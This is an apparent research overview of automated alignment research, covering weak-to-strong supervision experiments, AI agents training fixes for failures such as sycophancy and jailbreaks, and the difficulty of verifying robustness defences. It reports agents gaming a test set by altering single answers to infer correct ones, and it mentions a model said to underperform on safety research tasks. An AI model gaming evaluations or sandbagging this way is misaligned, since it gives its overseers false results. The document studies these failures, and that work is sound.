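Two experiments at Anthropic tested AI agents on alignment problems directly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They scored each method by

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

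If the teacher scores 60%, training on correct labels gives 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The method would probably score below 0.97 on new data, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well on the test set. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new subjects, one worked on both mathematics and code, but the other failed on code. They also tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, though the team suspected that its own adaptation of the idea was at fault.

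The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the overall score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely tight.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a broader range of problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy. For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip. Its score was the geometric mean of its gains on several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero.

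For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make 150 attempts is much of the advantage of AI-run research. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

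The methods generalised better than those in the earlier experiment. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for only one benchmark. In later runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

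In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on automated behaviour audits. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for roughly 2,400 training examples, but the audits covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

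In Chen and colleagues' study, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), however, reports that the best results still come from agents working with people, who play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. These findings are compatible because the second study was about creating benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues had already chosen theirs. Agents may need little help raising a score but a lot of help deciding what it should measure. Wen and colleagues likewise expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

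AI agents don't seem to have set a robustness record on CIFAR-10. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) worked on CIFAR-10, but their goal was to train a network to 96% ordinary accuracy as fast as possible. They cut the training time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds.

The lack of an AI-produced record is weak evidence of what agents could do, since few people have been trying to beat the record, with or without AI. The budgets in these experiments were also too small for a direct attempt. Forty hours on an H100 allows at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a seventh of what it took to train the record-setting network.

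### Why more proposals may not mean more solutions

The first machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17.4 million lines long, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Nobody had to read the original to know that it was right, because a program checked each step.

Anyone can easily check a successful attack on an image classifier by confirming that the altered image is within the allowed limit and that the network misclassifies it. A successful defence is harder to check, because no number of failed attacks proves that it works.

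This limits how much generating more ideas can achieve. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 defences, of which 2 work, and a standard set of attacks wrongly passes 5% of the others. About 52 defences pass, but only 2 of them work. With 10,000 proposals, about 520 pass and 20 work, so an expert who needs two days to judge each candidate has almost three years of work instead of three and a half months. In practice the share of false successes would probably rise too, because agents that can see the test score will learn to satisfy the test. MeanSparse set apparent records by satisfying the test, although nobody intended it to.

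Certified robustness is much closer to mathematics, because a program checks the proof and later attacks can't lower the score. The weak point is the verifier. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers, and an agent rewarded for certificates might well find such a bug before it finds a better network. Developers could also use AI to check the verifiers' code, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale.

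If AI-run research speeds up progress on any part of the robustness problem, certified accuracy should be among the first measures to improve. The record certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 has been about 42% since 2023, so a sudden rise would be easy to notice.

### Can anyone judge a defence in two days?

In 2024 Carlini said that two days were enough to judge an image defence and that probably nobody could do the same for a language model. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini explains that images are so convenient because gradients let an attacker find a classifier's errors automatically, while people have to look for bugs in compiled software one by one.

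The claim about images still looks right, with some allowance for mistakes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report, which Carlini co-wrote, gave wrong results because a bug made the changes to the images ten times larger than allowed. The defence still failed after the correction, but the episode shows that experts can get a routine check wrong.

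AI agents can do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences without help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of the real ones, whose code is much messier. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences by itself, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably break many more of the real defences.

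For language models, Carlini's remark still seems to hold. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several jailbreak defences with attacks designed around each one, as good practice requires, but the researchers couldn't test one defence this way within their budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that results depend on the attacker's budget, because a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defence. A test result therefore amounts to something like "nobody broke this for $14,000". That helps a company decide whether to release a model, but a forecaster can't conclude from it that the problem is solved.

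### Automation helps attackers and evaluators too

Better automated attacks would solve the worst part of the checking problem, because weak defences would fail within hours instead of standing until a specialist had time to look at them. Talluri's testing program, for instance, screens for spoiled gradients before it runs attacks that need more compute, and 92% of the configurations it flagged on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had them. Researchers would waste less time building on false results, though published robustness scores might fall at first as hidden weaknesses came to light.

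Real attackers can also use AI to speed up their work. In Howe and colleagues' tests, the attacker gained when both sides used more compute on a model of fixed size, though larger models helped the defender. Easier research therefore doesn't clearly favour either side, and practical security will probably grow less than research effort does.

### Which alignment problems should speed up most?

Alignment research includes both "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, and "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who draw this distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe to deploy.

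Even choosing what to study is partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's label for the better proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could make mistakes on such tasks harder to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same errors. If five studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they all rest on the same assumption. A safety team that doesn't know about the shared assumption would be far too confident.

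Deliberate sabotage of the research by AI systems, which their argument doesn't require, may be a separate problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If such behaviour were common, alignment research would gain less from AI than other research does.

If the speed of AI-run research is limited by how easily results can be checked, AI will probably speed up work on some problems much more than others. The last column is a judgement based on that assumption alone.

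| Problem | What agents can check cheaply | What remains hard to check | Likely speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Whether a proof covers an image | Safety outside the threat model | Large |
| Known failures, such as sycophancy | Scores on several benchmarks | Failures nobody has described | Large |
| Reward hacking | Use of known or planted loopholes | Loopholes the developers missed | Moderate to large |
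| Resisting manipulated instructions | Whether a model obeys planted instructions | Attacks nobody has tried | Large for known attacks, smaller for the worst case |
| Interpretability | Whether a tool finds a planted flaw | Whether an explanation is complete | Moderate |
| Detecting deception | Whether a detector catches planted lies | Deception that a model has learned to hide | Small to moderate |
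| Scalable oversight | Performance on questions with known answers | Judgement on work that people can't grade | Small |

The speed-up also depends on how long each check takes. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each required only about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many such runs to measure a rare one. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving under these conditions, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

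Wen and colleagues argue that a general method for training strong models under weak supervision would help with the worst cases, the problems that people can't grade, and that agents can work on this method now because its test questions have known answers. This is the most hopeful argument for scalable oversight, and it would justify moving that row of the table up. But it depends on the method still working when the answers are unknown, and so far one of the agents' best ideas has not produced a clear gain even on a production model whose results the researchers could measure.
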